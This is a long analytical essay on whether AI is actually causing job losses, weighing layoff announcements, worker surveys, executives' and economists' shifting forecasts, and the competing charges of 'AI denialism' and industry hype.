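Blaming layoffs on AI makes a chief executive sound more forward-looking than admitting the mistake of hiring too many people, and the executive may hope it will raise the share price. But investors took recent layoff announcements as a bad sign about the companies' prospects, according to a Goldman note quoted by LatestLY.

In late 2025, Goldman found that companies that discuss AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than other companies (Fortune, 2025), although it found no relationship between AI exposure and jobs across the economy. These companies may be sincere in what they say about AI, or they may have cut hiring because they were struggling and then looked for a flattering explanation.

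Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Andy Challenger says that blaming layoffs on AI can please investors but drive away current and future employees, and he expects companies to become more careful as regulations appear. Montefiore's union contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders if it were replacing people with AI, which gives the hospital a reason to deny doing so. Customers may also object if they expect to have to argue with a bot about an insurance claim.

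New York State requires companies with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to file a notice before a large layoff. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. By early 2026, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had ticked the box, Bloomberg reported.

Some companies may tell investors one thing and the state another, but Amazon's public statements mostly fit its answer on the state form. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI would shrink its office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October, Jassy said they were not really driven by AI, "not right now". Someone who read only the June statement would count the October cuts as AI layoffs.

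The empty boxes are some evidence that AI had not directly replaced many workers in large New York layoffs by early 2026. The evidence is weak because a company that ticks the box gains nothing and invites questions from journalists, unions and legislators.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast want employers to specify in layoff plans which work AI changes. Outsiders could then check an employer's claim that AI led to the layoffs. If a company says that software now reviews its invoices, for example, former employees can say whether that is true, and a later advertisement for invoice reviewers would be evidence against the claim.

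### What workers report

Workers have no share price to protect, so surveys of them offer a partial check on what employers say. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, by Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, describes a survey he commissioned from the polling company YouGov. Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, YouGov asked 1,250 US workers about their experiences with AI and their attitudes towards it. Even a small percentage in such a survey can represent a very large number of people, as it could if, for example, 3% of the workers said they had lost a job to AI.

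If 3% of US workers lost their jobs to AI, that would be nearly 5 million of the 164 million people in work, more than twenty times Challenger's total since 2023 for announced layoffs that employers blame on AI. It would still be far below the risk that workers see, since Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, find that the average US worker puts the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

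Layoffs that no one announced, including those at small firms, would explain part of the gap, and survey error might explain another part. In a sample of 1,250, 3% is about 38 people, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 2% to 4%. Online surveys also tend to exaggerate rare experiences, because a few people click the wrong answer or don't read the question. If 2% of the people who had never lost a job to AI said by mistake that they had, they would make up about two-thirds of the 3%.

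An earlier survey, Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, from the summer of 2025, covered 139 people who had lost a job in the past year. Of these, 73% said that AI or automation played no part in their job loss, and 14% weren't sure. Most of the remaining 13% said that AI had reduced the need for their role, and only 4% of the whole group said it had replaced them. The 13% is about 18 people, so the figure is imprecise. Still, it is higher than the 5% of announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025, so the survey doesn't support the idea that employers were blaming AI for far more job losses than workers were.

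Workers often can't know why they lost a job. A manager may say "restructuring" after buying software that does half the team's work, or "AI" when the company has run out of money. Some workers will blame AI because they have read about it, and others will blame a manager they disliked. Surveys of workers also tend to miss people who lost a job and gave up looking for another.

Asking people whether they have lost a job to AI also leaves out losses other than dismissal. A freelance translator who has half as many clients as two years ago may answer no because she is still working. A graduate who wanted a job at Klarna in 2024, when it wasn't hiring, and now works in a shop may also answer no.

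## What executives, economists and forecasters predicted

Amodei's forecast, like much of the public argument, is about possible future job losses, not the past losses that layoff counts and surveys of workers cover. By December 2026 it was still too early to judge most of these predictions, but several of the people who made them had changed their tone.

### Predictions and their dates

Some forecasts are bolder than Amodei's, which runs to May 2030. In 2025 the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. He has since backed away from that timeline, according to Roytburg's *Nobel laureate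 economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling* (2026).

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has long argued that AI will create as many jobs as it displaces. In late May 2026 he criticized executives who blame layoffs on AI. CTV News quotes him calling that explanation "just too lazy" and asking how companies could have laid people off because of AI two years earlier, when it became "productive and useful only six months ago". He has a point about some early announcements, such as Klarna's, since Klarna already needed to save money. But freelance writers and translators lost work well before late 2025, and so did the junior programmers whom firms with Copilot didn't hire. Huang's dates also weaken his case for optimism, because if AI became useful only in late 2025, a calm job market in May 2026 is little evidence of what the market will be like in 2028.

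| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, 2025 | AI replaces 80% of jobs | 2030 | Too early to check |
| Altman, before 2026 | A larger loss of entry-level office jobs | May 2026 | Wrong, by his own account |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI automates most white-collar work | August 2027 | Too early to check |
| Boston Consulting Group, April 2026 | AI "reshapes" over half of US jobs and replaces far fewer | 2028–29 | Too early, and "reshapes" is vague |
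| Huang, repeatedly | AI creates as many jobs as it displaces | No date | Impossible to check without one |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI doesn't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Holding so far: 4.2% in June, 4.0% in November |

Suleyman could be right that AI will be able to do most office tasks by August 2027 but wrong that employers will hand most of them over to it. Getting AI to that level would itself take fast progress, because when Epoch AI tried the best models on its staff's work this autumn, it would have rejected or revised everything they produced.

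### What Altman took back

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026. The bank's account, *We try to think out loud* (2026), quotes him as saying that OpenAI's technological predictions have been "roughly right" but that it has been "pretty wrong" about the effects on society and the economy. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* later reported "pretty wrong" as a remark about white-collar work. Altman was speaking more broadly about social and economic effects, and about OpenAI's predictions, not the industry's.

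Altman also said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar work by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) has a fuller version, in which he defends having raised the danger as a real risk and adds that "it still may" come about. He gave no figures for what he had expected or what had happened, so others can't work out how wrong he was.

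His explanation was that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his messages, signing itself as his AI, and then went back to answering some of them himself. This is a reasonable explanation of why a chief executive still writes his own messages, but it explains much less about why companies still employ junior analysts, whose spreadsheets nobody values for being made by a person.

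Altman also warned against treating the changes as far off, which he called "psychologically convenient." When asked why AI hadn't yet produced clearer productivity gains, he said it would take a little longer, but that he would be more concerned if people were still asking a year later. May 2027 is therefore a rough date for checking his new view.

### What Amodei added

Three weeks earlier, on 5 May, Amodei had shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei argued there that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He credited the argument to Alex Imas and to Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, and linked it to the Jevons paradox, named after the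 nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

CTV News reported this as 90% of *jobs* being automated, with people doing the remaining 10%. That is much grimmer than Amodei's prediction, which was about the tasks within a job.

The tenfold gain's effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand. If the price falls to a tenth, the occupation needs about three times as many people at an elasticity of 1.5, but about a third as many at 0.5. Amodei didn't claim to know which applies. He said that companies can do the same with less or do more with the same, and that the second "requires creativity". He also said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies", which could produce a "big disruption". Jevons's effect takes time, because customers have to discover that they want more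 and firms have to expand to supply it.

Later that month, the same week as Altman's Sydney interview, Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at a Vatican conference on AI ethics. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* quotes him as seeing "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale".

In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there is "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" even if everyone tries to prevent it. His reasons are that AI substitutes for human thinking more generally than earlier machines did and is changing the economy faster. In a footnote, he says that the pace may overwhelm the Jevons paradox, which he had cited in May.

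Amodei did not withdraw his forecast, so Roytburg's report that he, like Suleyman, has walked his timeline back goes too far. In May Amodei added a way the forecast might fail, and in June he explained why that might not be enough. But the essay doesn't repeat the forecast's numbers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied it, says that nobody can forecast with confidence how much disruption will come. It proposes government responses to unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10% and at unprecedented levels.

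*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), published on 25 November, reported that Amodei was still warning about entry-level office work "within the next five years". If those five years start from the article's date, the deadline has moved from May 2030 to November 2031. A five-year forecast that restarts whenever somebody repeats it can never be proved wrong, so anyone assessing Amodei's forecast should use the original date.

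### McCrory's explanation of the missing effect

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X about why AI had not visibly raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that, besides the unemployment figures, McCrory noted that there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), which summarises the essay, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers were changing occupations no faster than before. Meanwhile, AI output, adjusted for quality, was growing by more than 2,000% a year.

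McCrory attributes this to the models' "stubbornly jagged" abilities. A model may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, so somebody has to direct it and catch its mistakes. He cites records of how people use Claude, which show that those who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes an error. People who have used Claude for six months also succeed more often, and are more likely to treat it as a thinking partner. He argues that their experience wouldn't matter if AI could manage by itself.

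The six-month result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because people who get poor results may stop using Claude. That would raise the average among the remaining users even if nobody had learned anything. Usage records also cover only Claude users, so they can't show whether graduates are failing to find work.

McCrory gives a good reason why whole occupations haven't disappeared, but an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it, as in the accounting firm. A full explanation of why employers haven't cut staff must also include slow adoption, customers who want more work, or savings that are still too small to matter.

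McCrory wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". The last clause makes the prediction hard to refute, since people would argue about the cause of any rise. The prediction is also easy to get right, because almost all the divergence between the mild and extreme futures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which McCrory co-wrote two months later, comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write there that the small effects so far could mean that AI's effects will stay modest or that a much more extreme change has only just begun. Little change in unemployment by July 2027 would also be consistent with both.

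### Economists who became more worried

While executives were softening their warnings, some economists were coming to expect larger effects from AI. Imas told the *New York Times* that he was "definitely on the more skeptical side" when ChatGPT came out, because it made too many mistakes for professional work. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem before answering, and began to see AI as potentially an "industrial revolution-scale event, if not more".

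Molly Kinder, who studies AI at Brookings, changed her mind after trying the coding tools and agents that spread in early 2026. She realised she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research, work she had done herself early in her career. She thinks work that involves clients or strategic decisions may be safe for now, but that anyone who could do their job "locked in a closet with a computer" will eventually be in trouble.

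Neither Imas nor Kinder cited new employment figures. Both were persuaded by what a model could do, in Kinder's case for her own work. Her account is slightly closer to evidence about jobs because she described work she would no longer hire someone to do, but she is only one employer. Unemployment among new graduates did reach 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, but the general slump in hiring could explain much of the rise.

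Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he doesn't think AI has hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming". Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, was less impressed by the models' abilities. "There's plenty of technology that could have changed things and didn't," she said, citing hospitals that kept records on paper for decades after they could have digitised them.

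Imas is one of the newly worried and also the source of Amodei's most reassuring argument. These positions are consistent because he thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI spreads. If it spreads slowly, new roles have time to appear, and the disruption resembles earlier ones. If it spreads fast, he expects "really wacky things". Anton Korinek, who took leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic, goes further. Economists mostly avoid discussing AI that is better than people at everything, and he calls this avoidance "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea".

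### Surveys of economists and forecasters

Journalists tend to quote people with striking views, so surveys give a better idea of what experts in general expect. The most useful survey appears in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners asked economists, AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public how AI would affect the US economy.

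| Survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters, 401 members of the public | The US economy and AI's abilities | Substantial AI progress by 2030, economic growth of 2.5% a year, a small fall in labour force participation |
| Korinek and colleagues, August 2026 | 10,980 US adults | AI's abilities and use, and how long displaced workers take to find jobs | Answers that imply about 5% unemployment in 2030 |
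| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | When machines will be able to do every occupation | 2116 |

The median respondent in every group in the Karger survey expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall only about as much as an ageing population would explain. Their growth forecast of 2.5% is far short of an economic revolution, though it is above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters usually assume for the medium run.

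Respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave it a 14% chance and expected that it would bring faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. An economist can therefore call mass displacement unlikely and still give about a one in seven chance to the scenario that leads to it.

The survey of US adults that Anthropic ran with its scenarios needs more careful interpretation because respondents did not forecast unemployment themselves. They answered questions such as when AI would manage eight tasks of increasing difficulty and how widely others would use it, and the economists ran the median answers through their model. Perhaps no respondent gave the median answer to every question. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

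AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the median date for every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a set of tasks and both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. In a single year, the first date had also moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, so neither deserves much weight.

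### Disagreement about AI itself

Many people disagree about jobs because they disagree about how good AI will get. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

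Neither Patel nor Erdil was forecasting unemployment, but their dates differ enough to matter to a 25-year-old office worker. If Patel is right, AI could do her job around the end of Amodei's forecast period, whereas Erdil's date could well give her another decade. Patel may be inferring too much from mathematics, because a computer can check a proof more easily than anyone can check whether a client will like a marketing plan.

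Anthropic's economists used one set of equations to model scenarios for unemployment in 2030. AI raises it by a tenth of a percentage point in one scenario and takes it to nearly 12% in another, depending on the assumptions about AI's abilities, how fast employers adopt it and how much new work it creates.

But differing expectations about AI progress can't fully explain the disagreement. The median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected substantial progress by 2030 but hardly any effect on labor force participation. Gimbel and Kinder could agree on everything Claude can do and still disagree about how many employers will act on it.

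### Forecasts that help cause what they predict

Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, thinks gloomy forecasts can do damage whether or not they are accurate. In a *New York Times* essay on 22 June 2026, which Roytburg summarises, he wrote that "fear can actually help birth the reality". He argued that people who fear for their income put off spending, so sales fall and employers cut jobs they would otherwise have kept.

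His main precedent is the Great Depression. He argues that the crash couldn't have caused the Depression by itself, because only about 2% of American households owned shares in 1929. The Depression deepened because spending collapsed among people who had suddenly become unsure of their future income. He also cites research finding that a 1935 radio talk by President Roosevelt raised spending in cities where more people could hear it. His third example is the downturn of 1957–58, which journalists called the "Automation Recession" but which later looked like an ordinary recession.

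The radio study is the best evidence of the three because it compares places that differed in how much they heard. The 1957–58 case supports the claim that people blame machines for ordinary recessions, but it doesn't show that fear of machines caused one.

In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they expected AI to leave fewer jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. There is much less evidence that this fear is reducing employment. Unemployment was lower in November than in June. In one experiment, German tax advisers who learned how much of their staff's work computers could do didn't detectably change their hiring plans, though the experiment didn't test how fear affects household spending.

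If Shiller is right, unemployment could reach 10% by 2030, as Amodei forecast, even if AI had replaced far fewer people than that figure implies. The forecast could also fail because people believed it. Amodei says he issues warnings so that governments and companies can prepare, and if they prepared well enough, unemployment would stay below the level he predicted.

### Capability forecasts and employment forecasts

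So far, forecasts of AI's abilities have held up better than forecasts of its effect on employment. Altman said much the same about OpenAI's record. Experts who misjudged AI's abilities often underestimated them, as the researchers' shrinking timelines and Patel's change of mind suggest. The job forecasts that have proved wrong so far mostly overestimated losses. Altman expected more job losses among entry-level office workers by 2026 than he saw, and Hinton expected software to make radiologists unnecessary.

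This is unsurprising, because a forecast of mass displacement is right only if a forecast of AI capability is right and several other conditions hold. Tawil's three premises are that AI can do most office tasks, that employers adopt it quickly and lay people off, and that new jobs don't make up the loss. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that all three are true.

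However, the record is short, and Altman was judging his own forecasts. An employment forecast can also be right about the direction but too early, and the gap among young workers in exposed occupations is at least in the direction Amodei predicted.

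## The charge of denial and the charge of hype

When forecasts differ this much, people start explaining them by the forecasters' motives. Some say doubters are shielding themselves from bad news, and others say AI companies are advertising. Both accusations are hard to answer because nobody can prove they don't have a motive.

### What doubters are supposed to be denying

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political writer Yascha Mounk identifies three kinds of "AI denialism" in the press. Some articles call AI incompetent. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. The rest argue that people have greatly overstated its effect on the economy. Mounk calls attempts to play down the coming revolution "little more than cope" ("cope" is slang for a comforting story people tell themselves).

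He treats the three differently, though. He thinks anyone who has used a chatbot can see that AI is not incompetent. On the economy, he concedes that large-scale disruption of office work is "so far conspicuous by its absence" and that the promised productivity gains are missing too. He considers it "at best an open question" whether new jobs will replace the lost ones, as they did after earlier inventions, so it is odd to call people denialists for taking one side of it.

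In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, instead criticises people who say that AI progress has stalled, that AI output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. He calls denial "the first stage of grief", a reaction to the prospect that humans will lose "cognitive supremacy". A pensioner would suffer that loss as much as an accountant, so Rosenberg's theory can't explain why people with threatened jobs in particular would doubt that AI threatens them. He mentions jobs only briefly, when he predicts a devastating effect on creative work.

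His evidence against a bubble is also mixed. He cites a McKinsey report that 20% of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025. Only the McKinsey figure supports his case, because investment also rises during bubbles.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students at Boston University, make the most careful version of the charge of denial. They argue that AI threatens the income and status of writers, artists and academics, and that many of them have responded by accepting weak arguments against it: that chatbots are too unreliable for serious work, that they are an environmental disaster and that companies built them on theft.

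Doubt about job losses is not on that list. Kumar and colleagues include mass unemployment among the worries that deserve more attention, and they say they don't know whether automation is already causing large-scale disruption. Anyone who cites them to show that doubters are in denial about jobs has misread them. The people they describe want reasons to condemn AI, and mass unemployment would give them a strong one.

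Others accuse economists of a blind spot, which need not come from fear. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, says mainstream economists have "tunnel vision" and young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits. Byrnes also thinks economists trust familiar rules too much.

### The argument rebuilt

Applied to jobs, the charge of denial needs three premises:

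1. It is evident that AI will eliminate much knowledge work.
2. The people who doubt this have something to lose if it is true.
3. That loss explains their doubt better than the evidence does.

AI can clearly do a lot of office work. Someone who says in December 2026 that chatbots can't write working code is wrong. But the claim that employers will need far fewer people requires further argument, and Mounk offers several.

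He points out that the internet transformed the economy even though investors overvalued internet companies in 2000. But the internet didn't eliminate office work, so the comparison supports the doubters' view at least as much as his.

He also argues that large productivity gains won't come until firms reorganise. In medicine, he says, AI now matches the most skilled doctors at many key tasks, but practice has hardly changed, because regulation is strict and doctors have every incentive to avoid being replaced. This is a good argument, and Narayanan uses much the same one to predict that change will be slow. Mounk says these barriers can't last forever, but many doubters dispute only how long they will last. In his own example, self-interest affects what happens as well as what people believe, because doctors who fight to keep their work make it more likely that displacement will be slow,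 however clearly they see what AI can do.

His strongest argument is that no earlier machine could outperform most people at most tasks, so the pattern of new jobs replacing lost ones may end. He compares today's reassuring economists to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population described history well until about the time he wrote it and then failed. The comparison shows that a long-standing pattern can end but gives no reason to expect this one to end by 2030.

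Some doubters do have something to lose, as the charge of denial assumes. But Andreessen Horowitz, which has billions invested in AI companies, calls the job apocalypse "a complete fantasy". Peter McCrory, who works for Anthropic, expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by mid-2027. Molly Kinder, by contrast, does the kind of desk research she now thinks AI will take over, and she became more worried after trying the new tools.

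People with similar stakes also disagree with one another. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight said AI would cause no net change in jobs, five predicted net losses and three predicted net growth. Their career interests are presumably similar, so those interests can't explain why their answers differ.

### A threatened worker can gain from either belief

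Another problem with attributing doubt to fear of loss is that people who fear loss can also have motives to believe the threat is large. A translator whose clients are starting to use AI may want to believe the threat is small so that she can sleep better, keep investing in her skills and reassure clients who wonder whether they still need her. But believing it is enormous would strengthen her case for regulation or compensation and let her think that losing a client was not her fault. If her friends dislike AI, the gloomier view may also be more popular with them. Kumar and colleagues describe opposition to AI as a signal of "moral seriousness and solidarity".

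Knowing that AI threatens a worker's job doesn't tell us whether she will doubt the threat or be alarmed by it. An accuser can call her doubt denial, or say that her alarm is panic to protect her income. To show that the motive matters, someone would have to find that threatened people doubt job losses more often than unthreatened people who have seen the same evidence. Psychologists can measure that difference, but the fact that she has a job to lose doesn't establish it.

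People also choose their work partly based on what they believe. Translators who expect AI to end their profession are more likely to retrain, so those who remain tend to be more confident. A survey of working translators could therefore find a lot of optimism even if none of them had distorted the evidence.

The charge of denial also doesn't easily explain why some economists changed their minds. According to a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Oman Observer, economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness", but some now take the threat seriously. They had as much to lose after the change as before it. One could reply that the evidence finally overcame their fear, but that would mean they based their beliefs on the evidence.

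### The genetic fallacy

Even if the three premises are true, only the one about AI's impact shows that the doubters are wrong. The other two explain how they went wrong. If AI's impact is not evident, the doubters' motives can't make it evident. Either way, their motives don't show that AI will eliminate knowledge work. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy.

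Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't dismissing criticisms because of the critics' motives, and this is mostly true. They grant that accusing critics of motivated reasoning doesn't refute their arguments, and then answer the criticisms one by one. Their essay also repeats a joke from the psychologist Paul Bloom that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But taxi drivers know a lot about the taxi business, and few of them would have called Uber harmless.

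Scott Alexander discusses this problem in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). If a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more at stake but may also know more. Alexander finds no clear rule for when to trust the more affected person less and when to trust them more. He suspects most people choose whichever rule favours their own side.

The origin of a claim matters when the claim has no other support. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million US jobs in ten years. Matthew Scherer writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that the number came mainly from ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to analyse federal job descriptions. This objection is serious because there is little other reason to believe the number.

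Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, comes close to Mounk's idea of a denialist. He argues that language models will always make things up, that agents often amplify the errors, and that AI can't be causing mass job losses because it hasn't raised productivity. Readers can check these claims without knowing his motives, and the claims have held up poorly. As evidence that AI slows programmers down, he cites METR's trial of tools from early 2025, but METR no longer considers that trial a guide to the present. Jobs can also disappear without much gain in productivity, as happens with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers but are only slightly more productive.

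His warning about a crash is stronger. He reports that large technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more and more of it borrowed, and that many data-centre loans fall due within a few years. If AI pays off later than lenders expect, a crash could put many people out of work even if the technology eventually works as promised.

### Replies to the word "denialism"

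Emily Bender, a computational linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", replied to another of Rosenberg's articles with *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She objects that people use the charge of denial to dismiss opponents "out of hand" as frightened, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She also notes that Rosenberg never names the "pundits" and "influencers" he argues with. That complaint is fair, because readers can't check whether unnamed people ignored the evidence.

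Bender overreaches when she says that none of those descriptions is true of people who oppose AI, because too many people oppose it for anyone to know that. She also mentions that Rosenberg runs an AI company, but that is no better an argument against him than a writer's salary is against the writer.

The business school professor Ethan Mollick has urged critics to test AI on the hardest cases they can find. Bender refuses because she doesn't think it is her job to test companies' products for them. That is reasonable for someone who mainly studies the harm AI does, but someone who doubts that AI can do an accountant's work needs such tests. The Remote Labor Index, on which even the best model failed more than four-fifths of freelance projects, supports that doubt much better than an argument about what language models are.

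Richard Stevens, a lawyer, makes a more precise objection in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He says Rosenberg switches between denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, and denial, which is a way of coping with distress. By this definition of denialism, someone who says AI systems never improve is a denialist, but someone who says employers will replace few accountants by 2030 isn't, because there is no established fact about 2030 to reject.

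Stevens's distinction is equally useful whether or not he wants machines to fall short. Readers might suspect that he does, because he is a fellow of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, which asks readers to support its work on AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

### A programmer examines his own motives

In May 2026 the programmer Mark Seemann suspected himself of denial. He had published a series of articles on the ploeh blog about the dangers of using AI to write software, and he worried that he was reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted. His stronger motive was love of programming, which had felt like getting paid to solve puzzles, and he had no wish to manage AI agents instead. He thought money mattered less, because he was close to retirement age and would get by.

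He decided that most of his concerns were probably irrelevant. But he wrote that even if nine in ten were, one might turn out to be a real problem, and he wondered which. He can't find out which one by examining his motives. If he worries that AI makes software less reliable, for example, he has to check whether programs written with AI fail more often.

Self-examination also depends on how well people know themselves. Seemann says money isn't his main motive in a post where he also invites organisations to hire him. Readers can't tell whether that's true, and Seemann may not be able to either.

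He accepts what the models can do and expects change "at breakneck speed", but he doubts whether the resulting software will be safe and correct. His motives may well influence his reasoning, but they have not led him to deny that AI threatens his work, so he is a poor example of the denial that Mounk and Rosenberg describe.

Alexander thinks this is the most useful way to argue about bias. People know more about their own motives than strangers do, and they can act on what they find. He suspects he is biased against communism because communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best arguments in them. An office worker who suspects herself of denial could give a current model a week of her own work and see how much she would have to redo.

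### The charge of hype

The opposite accusation is that AI companies profit from frightening people. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, writes that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch". Olson recalls that Altman warned in 2023 of a threat to human civilisation, and says executives have since moved on to the threat to jobs. David Stout (2026), in *The billion-dollar justification*, also argues that the AI giants need people to fear for their jobs. Stout heads an AI company himself, webAI, and may have his own reasons for wanting people to distrust the giants.

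The charge of hype has the same structure as the charge of denial. It assumes that the forecasts of job losses go well beyond the evidence, that AI companies benefit from fear, and that this benefit explains the forecasts better than sincere belief does.

Amodei's forecast goes well beyond anything in the employment data so far, but so would any forecast of a sudden change. AI companies could also plausibly gain from the fear such forecasts create. A finance director who hears that competitors are about to halve their staff may buy AI software to keep up. Investors may value the company that sells it by the wages it could replace, which are far larger than most software budgets.

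But fear also exposes these companies to regulation, taxes and public hostility. In the original interview with Axios, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models should go to the government for redistribution. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. Suggesting a tax costs nothing unless a government adopts it, and a company whose warnings raised its revenue by 5% would still gain after paying 3%. Amodei gave somewhat better evidence of sincerity in his June 2026 essay, where he wrote that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its proposals on AI testing and job displacement.

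People can also sincerely believe claims that serve their interests. Kumar and colleagues think AI executives aren't necessarily lying and have more likely "drunk their own Kool-Aid". Amodei seems to have formed his belief before most of the money came. He worked at OpenAI on the idea that models would keep improving with more data and computing power, and later co-founded Anthropic. People who expect AI to transform work are the most likely to start AI companies, just as translators who trust in their profession are the most likely to stay in it. The money may still make the belief harder to give up.

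In another column from early 2026, Olson reports that OpenAI's leaders didn't expect ChatGPT to set off a market boom, and that Anthropic was shocked by the impact of its latest products. Companies that predict reactions this badly probably don't plan every warning for its effect on sales.

### From alarm to reassurance

By June 2026 Olson was explaining the opposite message in the same way. In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, she calls the softer tone of Altman and Amodei "fortuitously timed", because their companies were both preparing to sell shares to the public. She argues that businesses that buy AI like to hear about lower labour costs, but pension funds and ordinary investors may worry about a public backlash and regulation. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* calls both messages "partly public relations". It also notes that Jeff Bezos,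 who predicts a labour shortage, runs an AI company worth $41 billion.

The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) asks whether executives were trying to win back the public or had come to understand AI's role at work better. David Autor, an economist at MIT, gave the newspaper two possible explanations. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not "imploding" as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that it was "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy". PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* quotes both explanations. Tech Brew's *The AI job loss flip-flop* quotes only the second, which makes Autor sound as if he had accused the executives of acting from self-interest.

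A survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon gives some support to the other possibility. In January 2025, 46% of chief executives expected AI to cause major job losses. The figure was 24% in December 2025, according to Tech Brew, and 20% in May 2026, according to PYMNTS. The two outlets describe the question slightly differently, but most of the fall seems to have come months before Altman's change of tone. The survey also covered executives across many industries, most of whom had no AI company to list on the stock market, though they could have had other reasons to sound calm, such as keeping staff from leaving.

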